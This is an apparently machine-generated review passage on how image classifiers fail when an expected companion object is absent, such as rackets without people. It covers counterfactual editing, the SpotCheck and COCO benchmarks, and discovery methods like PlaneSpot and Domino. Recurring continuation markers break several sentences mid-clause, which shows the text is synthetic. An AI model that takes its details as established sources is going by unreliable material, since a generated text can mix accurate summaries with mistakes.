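### Removing the companion and nothing else

To establish the cause, one needs to remove the companion while keeping the target's size, pose and setting the same. The grey boxes that Plumb and colleagues used in SPIRE only approximate this, and newer studies use generative editors instead. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) uses such an editor to remove a concept from an image and measures the resulting fall in the classifier's confidence:

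$$\Delta P = f(x) - f(x').$$

Here $f(x)$ is the confidence in the target class for the original image and $f(x')$ is the confidence after the removal. Unlike SPIRE's change rate, this measure includes changes in confidence that do not cross the detection threshold.

A convincing test for rackets and people would combine this measurement with several controls:

1. Remove the person from photographs with a racket and a person, leaving the racket's pixels untouched.
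2. Remove an unrelated object of about the same size from the same photographs, where there is one.
3. Run the editor again with an instruction to change nothing, to measure the effect of the editing alone.
4. Collect new photographs of rackets with and without people, matched for the racket's size and the setting, and check that the classifier does worse without people.

Plumb and colleagues propose a version of the last step for checking any suspected blindspot. Someone writes a description of the group, and the researchers then gather new images that fit it without knowing how the classifier performs on them. The tench photographs are a small example of this.

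*UNMASK* (2026), which studies text classifiers, makes the same distinction between correlation and cause. It counts a feature as a cause only if removing it lowers the predicted probability by more than a set amount and the change is statistically significant. It excludes features whose removal raises the probability, so an image test with the same rule would miss negative patterns, such as cats and ties.

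Objects that people hold are a harder case. A hand covers part of the tench, so an editor that removes the hand must invent the hidden part of the fish, which changes the target. The edited image also shows a fish hanging in mid-air. If the classifier's confidence falls, the cause could be the missing hand, the invented part of the fish or the strange scene.

Adding an object avoids some of these problems. Suppose a classifier misses a racket in a photograph where it leans against a fence. An editor could add a bystander who doesn't touch or cover the racket to one copy of the photograph, and a bin of the same size to another. If the classifier detects the racket with the bystander but not with the bin, the absence of a person very probably caused the original miss.

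### Keeping the edit from spoiling the test

Generative editors make mistakes that could invalidate such tests. *CrimEdit* (2025) notes that simple in-painting models often put random objects into the space they fill. The system in *Interaction-Consistent Object Removal via MLLM-Based Reasoning* (2026) sometimes makes the opposite mistake and erases background items, such as ornaments on a sofa. If an editor removed the net along with the player, nobody could tell which one had helped the classifier detect the racket.

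Removing an object can also leave indirect evidence of it, such as its shadow. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) addresses this problem in tests of driving models by comparing three removal methods on a sample of 100 outputs, chosen to cover different camera views and object sizes. It then uses the selected method to remove 425 key objects, which required 3,246 masks because the objects appear in several video frames.

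Another approach is to edit only the easier photographs. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes objects from COCO images only if they cover between 1.5% and 20% of the picture and barely overlap other objects. It also excludes images with more than ten labelled objects. These limits protect the rest of the picture, but they would rule out many photographs of tennis players, who often fill more than a fifth of the image and overlap their rackets. The result might not apply to the pictures that raised the question.

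*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses two controls that would suit the racket test. The researchers instruct the same editor to preserve the image. They also compare removing objects that matter to the task with removing objects that should be irrelevant. The second control would be more informative if the irrelevant objects were as large as the relevant ones, since the editor has to invent more to fill a larger hole.

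*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from scenes to find out which ones most affect a model's description. The image editor may also change things outside the removed area, and these changes may be greater for larger objects, so an apparent effect of size could come from the editing. The researchers therefore remade all 1,306 edited scenes with a second editor of a different design. The main result held, with the models still depending more than people did on an object's size and central position, and less on whether it was a person. This check rules out explanations specific to one editor, though both editors could share a fault.

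Even a clean-looking edit can be hard to interpret. *PRISM* (2025) edited medical devices out of chest X-rays, but the original classifier still reported a device. The paper's explanation is that devices often appear in patients with pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, so the classifier probably uses signs of the disease to detect the device. Faint remains of the device could also explain the result. A classifier retrained with edited images correctly reported that the device was gone, but it may have learned to recognise traces of the editing.

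### Generating the whole scene

*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) generates photorealistic scenes instead of removing objects. The scenes contain an object alone, with neighbours that often accompany it in COCO (typical scenes), or with neighbours that rarely or never do (atypical scenes). Typical and atypical scenes with the same number of neighbours contain objects in similar positions and of nearly the same size, with median object sizes differing by at most 0.66% of the image area.

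The table shows F1 scores for DINOv3, a later version of DINO, after training on COCO. F1 combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 100. Here it covers every object in the scene, not only the target.

| Neighbours | Typical scenes | Atypical scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the background varies) | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| 1 | 91.0 | 79.2 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 64.2 |
| 3 | 88.3 | 54.0 |
| 4 | 88.6 | 48.0 |

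The first row is the most relevant to blindspots defined by absence. The classifier does as well on objects shown without any of the things that usually appear with them as it does on objects in typical contexts. Its performance falls only when unusual objects are also present. This classifier's failure is therefore closer to "ties with cats" than to "ties without people".

Gairola and colleagues asked people to list the objects in 100 scenes containing only the target object and 100 where it appeared with neighbours that never accompany it in COCO. People named the target in 98.3% of the first set and 97.3% of the second, while DINOv3 detected it in 98.0% and 67.0%. The unusual scenes are therefore not simply badly drawn, although the people saw an earlier version of the collection.

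The result does not apply directly to images of rackets without people. The researchers asked the image generator for uncluttered scenes with every object fully visible, and discarded any in which another model could not find all the objects. According to the Bayes calculation, a missing companion matters most when the target is hard to identify from its own appearance, and the targets in these scenes are usually easy to identify.

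Another set had smaller targets and one neighbour. For Co-DINO, a model that both finds and names objects, the difference between typical and atypical scenes was 2.2 points in this set, compared with 3.5 in the ordinary scenes with one neighbour. Smaller targets therefore did not increase the effect of an atypical neighbour. But "small" here means up to 4% of the image. A square object at that limit is about 45 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, far larger than many cups in photos of stadiums.

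Gairola and colleagues tested whether the usual arrangement of two objects, such as a rider above a horse, has an effect beyond that of which objects appear together. They found no measurable effect in 221 scenes covering 86 pairs, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

On COCO photographs, the same DINOv3 classifier scored 79.8 for objects with typical neighbours and 74.3 for objects with atypical ones. This 5.5-point difference is in the same direction as in the generated scenes, but much smaller than their average of 22.2 points. The photographs are not matched for object size. They also all contain at least one neighbour, so they don't show what happens when the usual companion is missing and nothing unusual replaces it.

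## How did absence come to define blindspots in benchmark tests?

Checking a suspected blindspot takes matched photographs or careful editing, and researchers build blindspot discovery methods to find candidates to check. To judge a method, they need to compare the groups it returns with the classifier's true blindspots, but nobody has a complete list of those for an ordinary classifier. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Systemic Error Detection Methods using Synthetic Images*, got around this with SpotCheck, a framework for training classifiers to have blindspots that the researchers chose. Blindspots defined by absence entered these tests first as a by-product of how SpotCheck describes images and later on purpose.

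### Why a score needs known blindspots

Without a list of true blindspots, researchers can still measure the error rate of the groups a method returns, but the error rate doesn't show whether a group is coherent.

Another option is to compare the groups with a few known blindspots. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes a discovery method called Domino and a framework for testing it on several kinds of group. Its motivating example is the chest tube, which many X-ray collections don't record.

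Plumb and colleagues object to how earlier tests of this kind scored methods. The test of Domino measured only precision, the share of a returned group that belongs to the true blindspot, so a method could get full credit for finding a small fragment of a blindspot. Another test also measured coverage but set its precision threshold too low. They also object that when the list of blindspots is incomplete, a group that matches none of them could be either a false alarm or a real but unlisted blindspot.

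### Absence in synthetic images

SpotCheck's classifiers report whether an image contains a square. A program draws the images, which always have a background and may contain squares, rectangles, circles and text. Each property has two possible values:

| Part of the image | Property | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Colour | White or grey |
| Background | Texture | Plain or speckled |
| Any object | Presence | No or yes |
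| Any object | Size | Normal or small |
| Any object | Colour | Blue or orange |
| Any object | Texture | Solid or striped |
| Square | Number | One or two |

Each dataset includes the square and one to three of the other objects. Six to eight properties vary, each taking one of two values with equal probability, and the rest stay fixed. Whether each of the dataset's objects is present always varies.

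A blindspot is a list of five to seven settings, and an image belongs to it if it matches them all. For example, the list could be "background: speckled; square: present; square colour: orange; text: present; circle: not present". A setting can also specify whether the square is in the upper or lower half of the image. The researchers mislabel every training image in the blindspot and label the rest correctly. They then train a ResNet-18 on these images and test it on correctly labelled ones. Their main experiments use 100 combinations of dataset, blindspots and classifier, with one to three blindspots per classifier.

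SpotCheck can generate a blindspot that includes "Circle: not present" without any theory about spurious objects, because presence is a property with two values and SpotCheck picks one at random. Absence comes up less often than presence because a blindspot can't require both "no circle" and "a blue circle", so SpotCheck sets an object's presence to "yes" whenever the random draw selects a second property of that object. The missing object can also be the square, in which case the wrong labels teach the classifier to predict squares that aren't there.

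The main difficulty with a group such as "ties without people" is that its images may have nothing in common except the tie. SpotCheck blindspots avoid this because each one fixes most of the properties that vary in its dataset, so its images look much alike even if one of the settings is an absence. In the example above, they all show an orange square and some text on a speckled background. A method could find this group from what its images contain, without detecting that the circle is missing.

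Other researchers have adopted the design. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) recreates SpotCheck with four varying properties to compare a new discovery method with one by Plumb and colleagues.

### Bicycles without a backpack

Plumb and colleagues added photographs from COCO in the longer version of their study, *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. They used 66,874 for training, 11,829 for choosing the best version of each classifier, and 44,584 for testing. The test set is unusually large because the discovery methods search it for blindspots.

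Each classifier detects one broad kind of object, either animals, vehicles or furniture. The researchers dropped images that show more than one type of that object, such as a dog and a cat for the animal classifier, so that the blindspots within a classifier don't overlap. They also balanced the data so that half of the images contain the target object.

The researchers chose the blindspots at random. A broad blindspot is a single type of object, such as "zebra". A narrow one combines an object of that type with the presence or absence of a second object of a different type. Their examples include "elephants with people", "dining tables with forks" and "bicycles without a backpack". Each blindspot was equally likely to be broad or narrow, and each narrow one was equally likely to be defined by presence or absence.

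The inclusion of absence was inspired by the observation that models "can incorrectly rely on the presence of spurious artifact objects" and therefore do worse on images without them. The source cited for this is SPIRE, which found that a model relied on the presence of people to detect rackets.

A pair of objects was eligible only if at least 100 training images showed the first object with the second and at least 100 showed it without. This rule makes sense if larger blindspots are easier to induce, as the researchers expected, but it excludes the kind of pair that motivated the design. With COCO's proportions, 66,874 images would include about 2,000 with a tennis racket, and only about 20 of those would have no person, too few to qualify. A target with 2,000 training images qualifies only if its companion is missing from at least 5% of them. By the Bayes calculation, a missing companion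 most reduces the odds that the target is present when the two almost always appear together, so the rule tends to remove the most severe cases.

As in SpotCheck, the researchers mislabelled the training images that belonged to each blindspot. They kept a classifier only if its recall on the test images was at least 20 percentage points lower inside each of its blindspots than outside it. Of the 90 classifiers, 65 passed, including 26 of the 30 with one intended blindspot, 20 of the 30 with two, and 19 of the 30 with three.

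In a separate set of experiments, each classifier had one blindspot, built around a type of object that had already worked as a broad blindspot. Even then, 12 of the 60 narrow blindspots failed the check, presumably because those classifiers had not learned the combination well enough. Mislabelling a chosen group therefore doesn't guarantee a blindspot in real photographs.

### From groups of images to a score

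Plumb and colleagues score a discovery method with four measures. Let $\Psi$ be a true blindspot and $G$ a group that the method returns. Blindspot precision is the share of the returned group that belongs to the true blindspot:

$$\text{blindspot precision} = \frac{|G \cap \Psi|}{|G|}.$$

If this exceeds a threshold $\lambda_p$, the group counts as part of the blindspot. Let $U$ be the set of all images in the groups that pass this test. Blindspot recall is the share of the true blindspot that $U$ contains:

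$$\text{blindspot recall} = \frac{|U \cap \Psi|}{|\Psi|}.$$

If this exceeds a second threshold, $\lambda_r$, the method has covered the blindspot. The discovery rate is the share of a classifier's true blindspots that the method covers. The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that are not part of any true blindspot.

Suppose a test set contains 100 ties without people, and a method returns three groups that don't overlap:

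| Returned group | Images | Ties without people | Blindspot precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cats wearing ties | 30 | 28 | 0.93 |
| Ties on hangers | 25 | 25 | 1.00 |
| Small or blurred ties | 58 | 30 | 0.52 |

With both thresholds at 0.5, as in the COCO tests, all three groups count. Together they contain 83 of the 100 images, so blindspot recall is 0.83 and the method covers the blindspot. With both thresholds at 0.8, as in SpotCheck, only the cats and the hangers count, so blindspot recall falls to 0.53 and the method misses the blindspot. Lowering either threshold to 0.5 would be enough for the method to cover it.

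If each group had to cover the blindspot alone, the method would fail even with the lower thresholds, because no group contains more than 30 of the 100 images. Plumb and colleagues allow groups to be combined because a user who saw several of them could work out the more general description. Combining groups matters most for blindspots defined by absence. When the researchers examined real classifiers, they listed four conclusions that required merging several groups of images, and two of these were about "ties without people" and "cups without dining tables".

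But the score credits the method with recognizing what the pictures in a group have in common, which the user still has to do. Someone looking at cats, hangers and blurred ties must notice that nearly all the pictures lack a person. With groups such as "blue circles" and "orange circles", the common element is visible in every picture. Two methods could have the same discovery rate even if users would find it much harder to name the blindspot from one method's groups than from the other's.

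The false discovery rate counts only the top-ranked groups that a method needed to reach its discovery rate, so returning a long list does not raise the rate. Calculating it also requires a complete list of true blindspots, which is available for the synthetic images but not for photographs. A COCO classifier may have natural blindspots besides the induced ones, and a method that found one would appear to have made a false discovery.

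### When "without" depends on how one divides the errors

The same failures can sometimes be described with or without an absence. Suppose a classifier fails on every image that contains a circle, text or both. Its blindspots could be listed as "circles" and "text without a circle", or as "text" and "circles without text", since both lists cover the same images.

A method would score zero if it returned one list and the benchmark used the other. Suppose the true blindspots are "circles" and "text without a circle", and all four combinations of circle and text are equally common. The returned group "circles without text" lies within "circles" but covers only half of it. The returned group "text" is split evenly between the two true blindspots, so its precision is 0.5 for each and it exceeds neither threshold.

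SpotCheck avoids this by requiring any two blindspots of the same classifier to have different values for at least two properties. The COCO tests avoid it by using a different type of animal, vehicle or furniture for each blindspot.

### Does the classifier need to notice the backpack?

The check on the COCO classifiers compares recall inside the blindspot with recall outside it. For "bicycles without a backpack", the outside group contains cars, buses and trains as well as the few bicycles with a backpack, so the check doesn't show that the absence of the second object, here the backpack, matters.

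Suppose the test set has 1,000 images of vehicles, of which 80 show a bicycle without a backpack and 20 show a bicycle with one. A classifier that misses every bicycle and 10% of the other vehicles has a recall of 0% inside the blindspot "bicycles without a backpack" and 88% outside it. That gap easily passes the check, but the real blindspot is "bicycles", with or without a backpack.

A classifier could easily learn to reject every bicycle if 80% of the training images of bicycles are labelled "no vehicle", since that is the best strategy for a network that can recognise bicycles but not backpacks. Comparing recall on bicycles with and without backpacks, as was done for rackets with and without people, would expose the problem.

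The scoring has the same weakness. A method that returned all 100 bicycles as one group would have a blindspot precision of 0.8 and a blindspot recall of 1. With thresholds of 0.5, it would get credit for discovering "bicycles without a backpack" even though it had only discovered bicycles. If the true blindspot were "bicycles with a backpack", the same group would have a precision of 0.2 and get no credit.

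Blindspots defined by absence therefore have an advantage when the second object appears in fewer than half of the target's images. Most of those images then lack it, so a group of all the target's images passes the precision threshold. When the second object is usually present, blindspots defined by presence have the advantage. In SpotCheck, each object is missing from half of the images and the threshold is 0.8, so returning every image with a square would not count as finding "squares without circles".

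### Wrong labels and natural dependence

The benchmark included absence because of a dependence that arose from correct labels. In COCO, a racket photographed without a person still had the label "tennis racket", but in the benchmark a bicycle without a backpack has the label "no vehicle". The classifier learns to reject these pictures, and may do so because it recognises the bicycle.

The two kinds of failure probably look different in an embedding. To fit the wrong labels, the network has to separate bicycles without backpacks from other vehicles, which favors placing them together. A classifier that depends on people to recognize rackets doesn't need to group rackets on fences with rackets on shelves. It may just detect too little evidence of a racket in either picture. Discovery methods that search an embedding for compact groups could then find the induced blindspot more easily than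 the natural one, though this is a guess that the experiments don't test.

The second object also plays a different role. A person counts as evidence for a racket, but the backpack in the benchmark need not be evidence for vehicles. Cars without backpacks keep their correct labels, so a backpack's absence matters only in pictures of bicycles. The researchers draw the pairs at random from the eligible ones, without favouring objects that usually appear together.

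Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that induced blindspots may differ from natural ones. They expect that a method that does badly on synthetic images will also do badly on real ones, but not that success will carry over. The same caution seems right when moving from induced to natural blindspots in photographs.

They had good reason to use wrong labels, since leaving groups out of training had not produced the intended blindspots. They also tried a weaker version in which only some of the group's labels were wrong:

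| Share of the group's labels that are wrong | Set-ups with the intended blindspot |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| 50% | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| 30% | 5 of 50 (10%) |

The detection threshold helps explain the steep fall. If 30% of the squares in a group have the label "no square", a confidence of 0.7 gives the lowest average training error on them. That still counts as a detection, so a classifier that learned to give this confidence would have no blindspot there. At 50%, the best confidence is exactly 0.5, and small differences between training runs determine whether the classifier detects the square.

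Partly wrong labels still wouldn't reproduce a natural dependence, because they lower the best confidence by the same amount for every square in the group, whether it is easy or hard to see. In a natural dependence, a missing person should matter little when the racket is clearly visible and a great deal when it is half hidden.

A closer test would keep all the labels correct and change how often the two objects appear together. Plumb and colleagues had already trained classifiers this way in the SPIRE study, on 13 pairs of COCO objects. The classifiers that came to depend on the second object could have served as a benchmark for discovery methods. When the two objects were strongly positively associated, images of the target without the second object would be a blindspot.

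That design would give researchers less control. Not every pair produces a clear dependence, and the size of the failure varies with the association, so researchers would need a cut-off to decide which failures count. A strong positive association can also cause false detections when only the companion is present, which adds another blindspot. But the test would measure whether a method can find the failure that led the researchers to include absence.

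### No separate score for absence

In their main COCO results, Plumb and colleagues compare classifiers with one, two and three blindspots, and broad blindspots with narrow ones. They don't compare blindspots defined by absence with those defined by presence. "Elephants with people" and "bicycles without a backpack" both count as narrow.

The synthetic results also don't separate blindspots defined by presence from those defined by absence. One comparison is between blindspots whose definition uses the circle and those whose definition doesn't, so it groups "circle: present" with "circle: not present". The researchers' 2022 version makes a similar comparison for the square's position. They also tested blindspot discovery on OpenImages photographs of birds, where every blindspot was a single type of bird, such as "chicken", and none involved absence.

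The COCO set-ups probably contain enough blindspots for a rough comparison. The 65 set-ups that passed the check contain 123 blindspots. About a quarter of these, or 31, should be defined by absence if such blindspots were as likely to pass as the others. The separate experiments with one blindspot per classifier add 48 narrow blindspots, about half of which should be defined by absence. That makes roughly 55 of each kind. The standard error of the difference in discovery rates would be as much as 10 percentage points, so the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points or more.

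Even a large difference would need careful interpretation. If absence were harder for a classifier to learn, more of the absence set-ups would have failed the check, leaving the easier cases. Groups containing every bicycle could also inflate the score for absence. A fair comparison would use only classifiers that do much worse on bicycles without backpacks than on bicycles with them, and a precision threshold higher than the share of bicycles that lack a backpack.

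## Can automatic methods find a blindspot defined by absence?

Blindspot discovery methods can find images from a blindspot defined by absence, but most are likely to split them into several groups based on what the images contain. Someone then has to notice what the images in every group lack. Some methods instead mark each concept on a list as present or absent, so they can identify the missing object directly if it is on the list.

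### From an embedding to a list of groups

Most discovery methods follow the same recipe. They convert each image into an embedding, often compress the embedding to fewer numbers, and then search for groups of similar images on which the classifier does badly. PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues introduced alongside their benchmark, is a simple example. To find a classifier's blindspots for ties, it takes the test images that contain a tie and does the following:

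1. It records the classifier's own embedding of each image and its confidence that the image contains a tie.
2. It compresses each embedding to two numbers, which give the image a position on a flat map. The program that does this, scvis, keeps similar images close together. Its original use was to identify types of cell, which also involves finding small groups among many points.
3. It rescales both map coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and adds a third coordinate, the confidence multiplied by a small weight $w$.
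4. It fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the points as a set of overlapping oval clouds, and treats each cloud as a group. A standard formula chooses the number of clouds by balancing a closer fit against added complexity.
5. It ranks the groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

The third coordinate, confidence, makes a large difference. On the 20 synthetic set-ups used for tuning, PlaneSpot's discovery rate (the share of a classifier's known blindspots that it covers) was 0.57 without the confidence, 0.95 with $w = 0.025$ and 0.87 with $w = 0.1$. At the best setting, the confidence spans only a fortieth of the map's width. Such a small weight may be enough because clouds can be very thin in one direction.

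The ranking places a blindspot lower when it is split across several groups. A group of $n$ images with $e$ errors scores $e^2/n$. Suppose a classifier misses the tie in 10 of 25 pictures of ties on hangers and in 100 of 1,000 pictures of people wearing ties. The hanger group scores 4 and the people group scores 10, so the hanger group ranks lower even though its error rate is four times as high. If a blindspot is split into four equal groups with the same error rate, each group scores a quarter of what the whole would.

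### How four methods performed

Plumb and colleagues compared PlaneSpot with three methods from 2021 and 2022. The last two columns give their discovery rates.

| Method | Embedding | Compressed to | Shape of the groups | Synthetic images | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | The classifier's own | 2 numbers | Gaussian clouds | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | The classifier's own | Not compressed | Gaussian clouds | 0.79 | 0.14 |
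| Domino | CLIP's | 128 numbers | Gaussian clouds | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | A separate network's, trained to resist small changes to its input | Not compressed | Branches of a decision tree | 0.43 | 0.09 |

Spotlight searches for dense regions of the embedding space where the classifier's errors are large. Domino groups images that are similar and on which the classifier makes similar mistakes. It uses CLIP, which embeds images and text in the same space, so it can also describe each group in words. Barlow builds a decision tree in which each split divides the images by whether one number in their embedding is above or below a threshold.

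All four methods did much worse on photographs, although the scoring there was more lenient. PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on COCO is uncertain. Each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so a 10-point difference could partly be due to chance.

The choice of embedding explains some of the ranking. Running Domino on the classifier's own embedding instead of CLIP's raised its discovery rate on synthetic images from 0.64 to 0.80, about the same as Spotlight's. CLIP was trained on images from the web, which look more like COCO's photographs than like drawings of striped squares. This probably helps explain why Domino beat Spotlight on COCO.

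Narrower blindspots were harder to find. On COCO, all four methods did worse on blindspots that involved two kinds of object than on those that involved one. On synthetic images, every method except Spotlight did worse as the number of conditions grew. All the COCO blindspots defined by absence involve two kinds of object, so the overall rates in the table probably overstate how often the methods find them. In some cases, though, the scoring rule makes these blindspots easier to count as found, since a group of all the bicycles can count as a discovery of "bicycles without a backpack".

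The right settings also depend on the blindspot. Spotlight's main setting is the minimum weight of a group. Values of 0.01 and 0.02 gave the same average discovery rate in tuning (0.88) but very different results on blindspots with five, six and seven conditions. Someone auditing an ordinary classifier has no list of true blindspots to tune against.

PlaneSpot failed on synthetic images mostly because it merged separate blindspots. On average, 57% of the images in the blindspots it failed to cover were in groups that combined several true blindspots. Most of the rest were in groups with too many images from outside any blindspot. In eight of the ten set-ups where merging was worst, the researchers could easily see the blindspots as separate areas on the map, so the grouping step had failed to use information that the map contained.

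### Why absence is hard to group

A Gaussian cloud suits a group of images that resemble one another, and pictures of cats wearing ties are likely to form one. Pictures of ties without people can fall anywhere outside the region where people appear, so covering them may take many clouds.

The map of COCO ties that Plumb and colleagues inspected by eye shows ties without people split into separate groups. Besides the group with cats, there is a low-confidence group of ties on teddy bears. Ties in pictures of buses form another, though they count as ties without people only if COCO's labels missed the driver. Even on synthetic images, some methods worked only because the scoring allowed several groups to count together.

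Frisbees without dogs or people are even harder to find. They have low confidence on the map, but the researchers describe them as looking "more like outliers than a proper cluster". A method that models where the images lie can easily merge such points into neighbouring groups.

A rough calculation shows how few images there may be to work with. PlaneSpot's formula for choosing the number of clouds, the Bayesian information criterion, accepts another cloud only if the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, rises by more than

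$$\frac{m}{2} \ln n,$$

where $n$ is the number of images and $m$ is the number of values needed to describe the cloud. In three dimensions, a cloud that can take any oval shape needs ten values. With COCO's proportions, the test set of 44,584 images would contain about 1,340 tennis rackets, of which about 13 would have no person beside them. The fit must then improve by $5 \ln 1340 \approx 36$.

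If the whole improvement came from those 13 images, each would contribute about 2.8, so the new cloud would have to make their positions about 16 times as probable. That is possible if the images form a tight cluster, but not if they are scattered. If they formed two separate clusters, their positions would have to become about 250 times as probable. The missed rackets all have low values on the confidence coordinate, which helps somewhat.

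Barlow's decision tree avoids this problem in principle because the images on one side of a threshold don't have to resemble one another. One branch might hold the images in which some feature is strong, and the other everything else. A person names the feature by looking at the images where it is strongest. Singla and colleagues, Barlow's developers, used it to find a blindspot for hogs that are not "pinkish animals". The map made by Plumb and colleagues shows lower confidence for brown hogs than for pink ones, which supports this finding.

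However, a hog that isn't pink must be some other colour, so "brown hogs" describes much the same failure without mentioning an absence, while "tennis rackets without people" can't be reworded this way.

In the tests, Barlow's ability to express absence did not make up for its other weaknesses. Its discovery rate on the tuning set-ups rose from 0.07 with trees three levels deep to 0.48 with eleven levels, so it needed many divisions to isolate a blindspot. Plumb and colleagues conclude that trees of this kind are not especially promising. A plausible reason is that the evidence for a person is spread over many numbers in the network's embedding, so a tree that tests one number at a time can't separate the images cleanly.

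### Searching for "without"

CLIP gives sentences and images comparable embeddings, so one could try to search for a blindspot by describing it in words. For example, one could write "a tie without a person", find the images with the closest embeddings, and measure the classifier's recall on them.

A description such as "a tie without a person" still contains the word "person". A model that recognised the nouns but ignored "without" would rank pictures of people wearing ties first, which is the opposite of the intended group. Captions probably give a model little practice with this distinction, because people rarely mention what a photograph lacks.

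*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduces NegBench, a test of this ability. The researchers start with the objects known to be in each picture, and a language model proposes others that could plausibly have been there. Where a dataset has no object labels, an object detector checks that the proposed objects are missing. The researchers then combine present and absent objects in captions, and a language model rewords them so that the model being tested can't succeed by learning one fixed phrase.

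NegBench has two tasks. In one, the model must find pictures that contain some things and lack others, and the researchers check the five pictures it ranks highest. In the other, it must choose the right description of a picture from options that differ only in what they affirm or deny. For a photograph of a tie on a hanger, the options might include "a tie and a person" and "a tie but no person". The researchers conclude that vision-language models do not understand negation.

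*NegVQA* (2025) reports a similar result for models that answer questions about pictures. It tested 20 such models and found significant limitations in how they handled negation. As the models grew, performance first fell and then rose, so larger models may overcome part of the problem. The paper cautions that its multiple-choice questions may not reflect how models handle negation in open-ended use.

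These results concern how the models process sentences. An image embedding can still reflect whether a person is in the picture, even if the model misinterprets "without a person". One could therefore avoid the word "without" by searching separately for "a tie" and "a person", then looking for images that match the first well and the second badly.

### Looking for what the failures lack

Subtraction also helps to describe a group that a method has already found. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, explain how Domino chooses its descriptions. It takes the average CLIP embedding of the group, $\bar z_{\text{group}}$, and subtracts the average for the class, $\bar z_{\text{class}}$. It then scores each candidate sentence, with embedding $z_{\text{text}}$, by how well it matches the difference:

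$$\text{score} = z_{\text{text}} \cdot (\bar z_{\text{group}} - \bar z_{\text{class}}).$$

Suppose, as a simplification, that each object in a photograph adds a fixed amount to its embedding and that these amounts are equally large. The score for an object then depends on how much more often it appears in the group than in the class. COCO's figures for ties give the following:

| Object | Ties without people | All tie images | Difference |
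|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | About 20% | About 1% | +19 points |
| Person | 0% | 95% | −95 points |

Domino returns the sentence with the highest score, so between these two it would choose the cat. The missing person has an effect five times as large, but "person" is at the bottom of the list, so reading from the bottom would reveal it. This could also help with merging groups, since one might have "cat" at the top and another "hanger", but both would have "person" at the bottom.

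Another approach skips the grouping and compares the images the classifier gets right with those it gets wrong. Bias-to-Text, which Konforti and colleagues use for comparison, captions the images, extracts keywords and favours those that match the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones. This picks out things that are present in the misclassified images, and a caption is unlikely to include "no person". Finding a missing object requires reversing the comparison to favour keywords that match the correctly classified images better.

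Chest drains show how well the reversed comparison can work. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' recall figures imply that a drain appears in about 67% of the collapsed lungs their network detects and only 11% of those it misses. A method that compared the two sets would find strong evidence for suggesting "chest drain", even if the missed cases didn't resemble one another.

*LADDER* (2024) uses large language models to help find and correct such errors. Its main experiments on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health used GPT-4o, and the researchers also tried Gemini and LLaMA. A language model may have learned from medical texts that doctors treat a collapsed lung with a drain, so it could suggest drains as something to check even if the reports mention them only occasionally.

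Once someone suspects that a classifier relies on chest drains, they can check more directly. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) describes a system that detects drains (chest tubes) as well as collapsed lungs, so it can sort the cases by whether a drain is present. It reports comparable performance with and without drains. However, only 39 of the 195 collapsed lungs in its data had no drain. With 39 cases, a recall of 85% has a standard error of about 6 points, so a moderate difference in recall could go unnoticed.

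The same comparison would barely work for tennis rackets. Nearly all of COCO's racket pictures contain a person, so people appear in about 99.5% of the pictures the classifier gets right and 96% of those it gets wrong. A difference of less than 4 points would be easy to overlook among hundreds of other words, even though the recall gap is far larger for rackets than for drains. The comparison works best when the companion is often missing, because its absence then accounts for a large share of the errors.

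### Generating the pictures

Rare groups are less of a problem if one can generate as many pictures as needed. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) presents PromptAttack, a method that does this. A person lists the properties to vary and the values each can take. For pictures of minivans, the properties were viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. The method puts each combination of values into a written prompt, and an image generator produces 16 pictures from it. The method then ranks the combinations by the classifier's median confidence in the correct class.

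The minivan list allowed 18,720 combinations. The researchers tested only 1,230, chosen so that every combination of values for any three properties appeared at least once. One failure involved small orange minivans seen from behind in a snowy forest. A vision transformer labelled 300 of 1,000 generated pictures of this kind "snowplow". Changing only the size, colour, weather or background caused at most 3% of such errors. The researchers also found 16 real photographs matching the description, and the classifiers they tested labelled 6 to 8 of them "snowplow".

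Naming the properties in the prompt matters for rare groups. In a test with 100 combinations of car type, colour and background, prompts that named the combination produced all of them in reasonable numbers, while the plain prompt "An image of a car" hardly ever produced some of them. A plain prompt for rackets could similarly yield many players and few rackets alone.

PromptAttack has no direct way to specify that something is absent. Leaving a value blank only omits the word from the prompt, and the generator may still add people even if the prompt doesn't mention them. Using "with no people" as a value would make the result depend on how well the generator handles negation. It is safer to describe scenes where people are unlikely, such as a racket on a shop shelf or in a cupboard, and check that the images contain no people. This tests only some examples of the blindspot, and the person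 writing the list of values must already suspect that people matter.

Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that a generated picture may not show the intended class, in which case the classifier is right to reject it. This is a particular concern for blindspots defined by absence. If few of a generator's training images show a racket without a player, it may produce a poor racket when prompted for one alone, and the classifier's failure would then look like dependence on people.

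### Testing hypotheses written as sentences

*GH-ESD* also starts from written descriptions but tests them on existing photographs. A language model suggests hypotheses about which conditions are likely to be difficult, such as "bicycle at night" or "bicycle lying on the ground". Another model describes regions of the images, and a language model turns recurring properties in these descriptions into further hypotheses. One such property is what partly hides the object (a person or a car, for example).

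For each object and hypothesis, a model that combines vision and language then judges whether the hypothesis fits. The method compares the model's raw scores for answering "yes" and "no" and converts them into a matching score:

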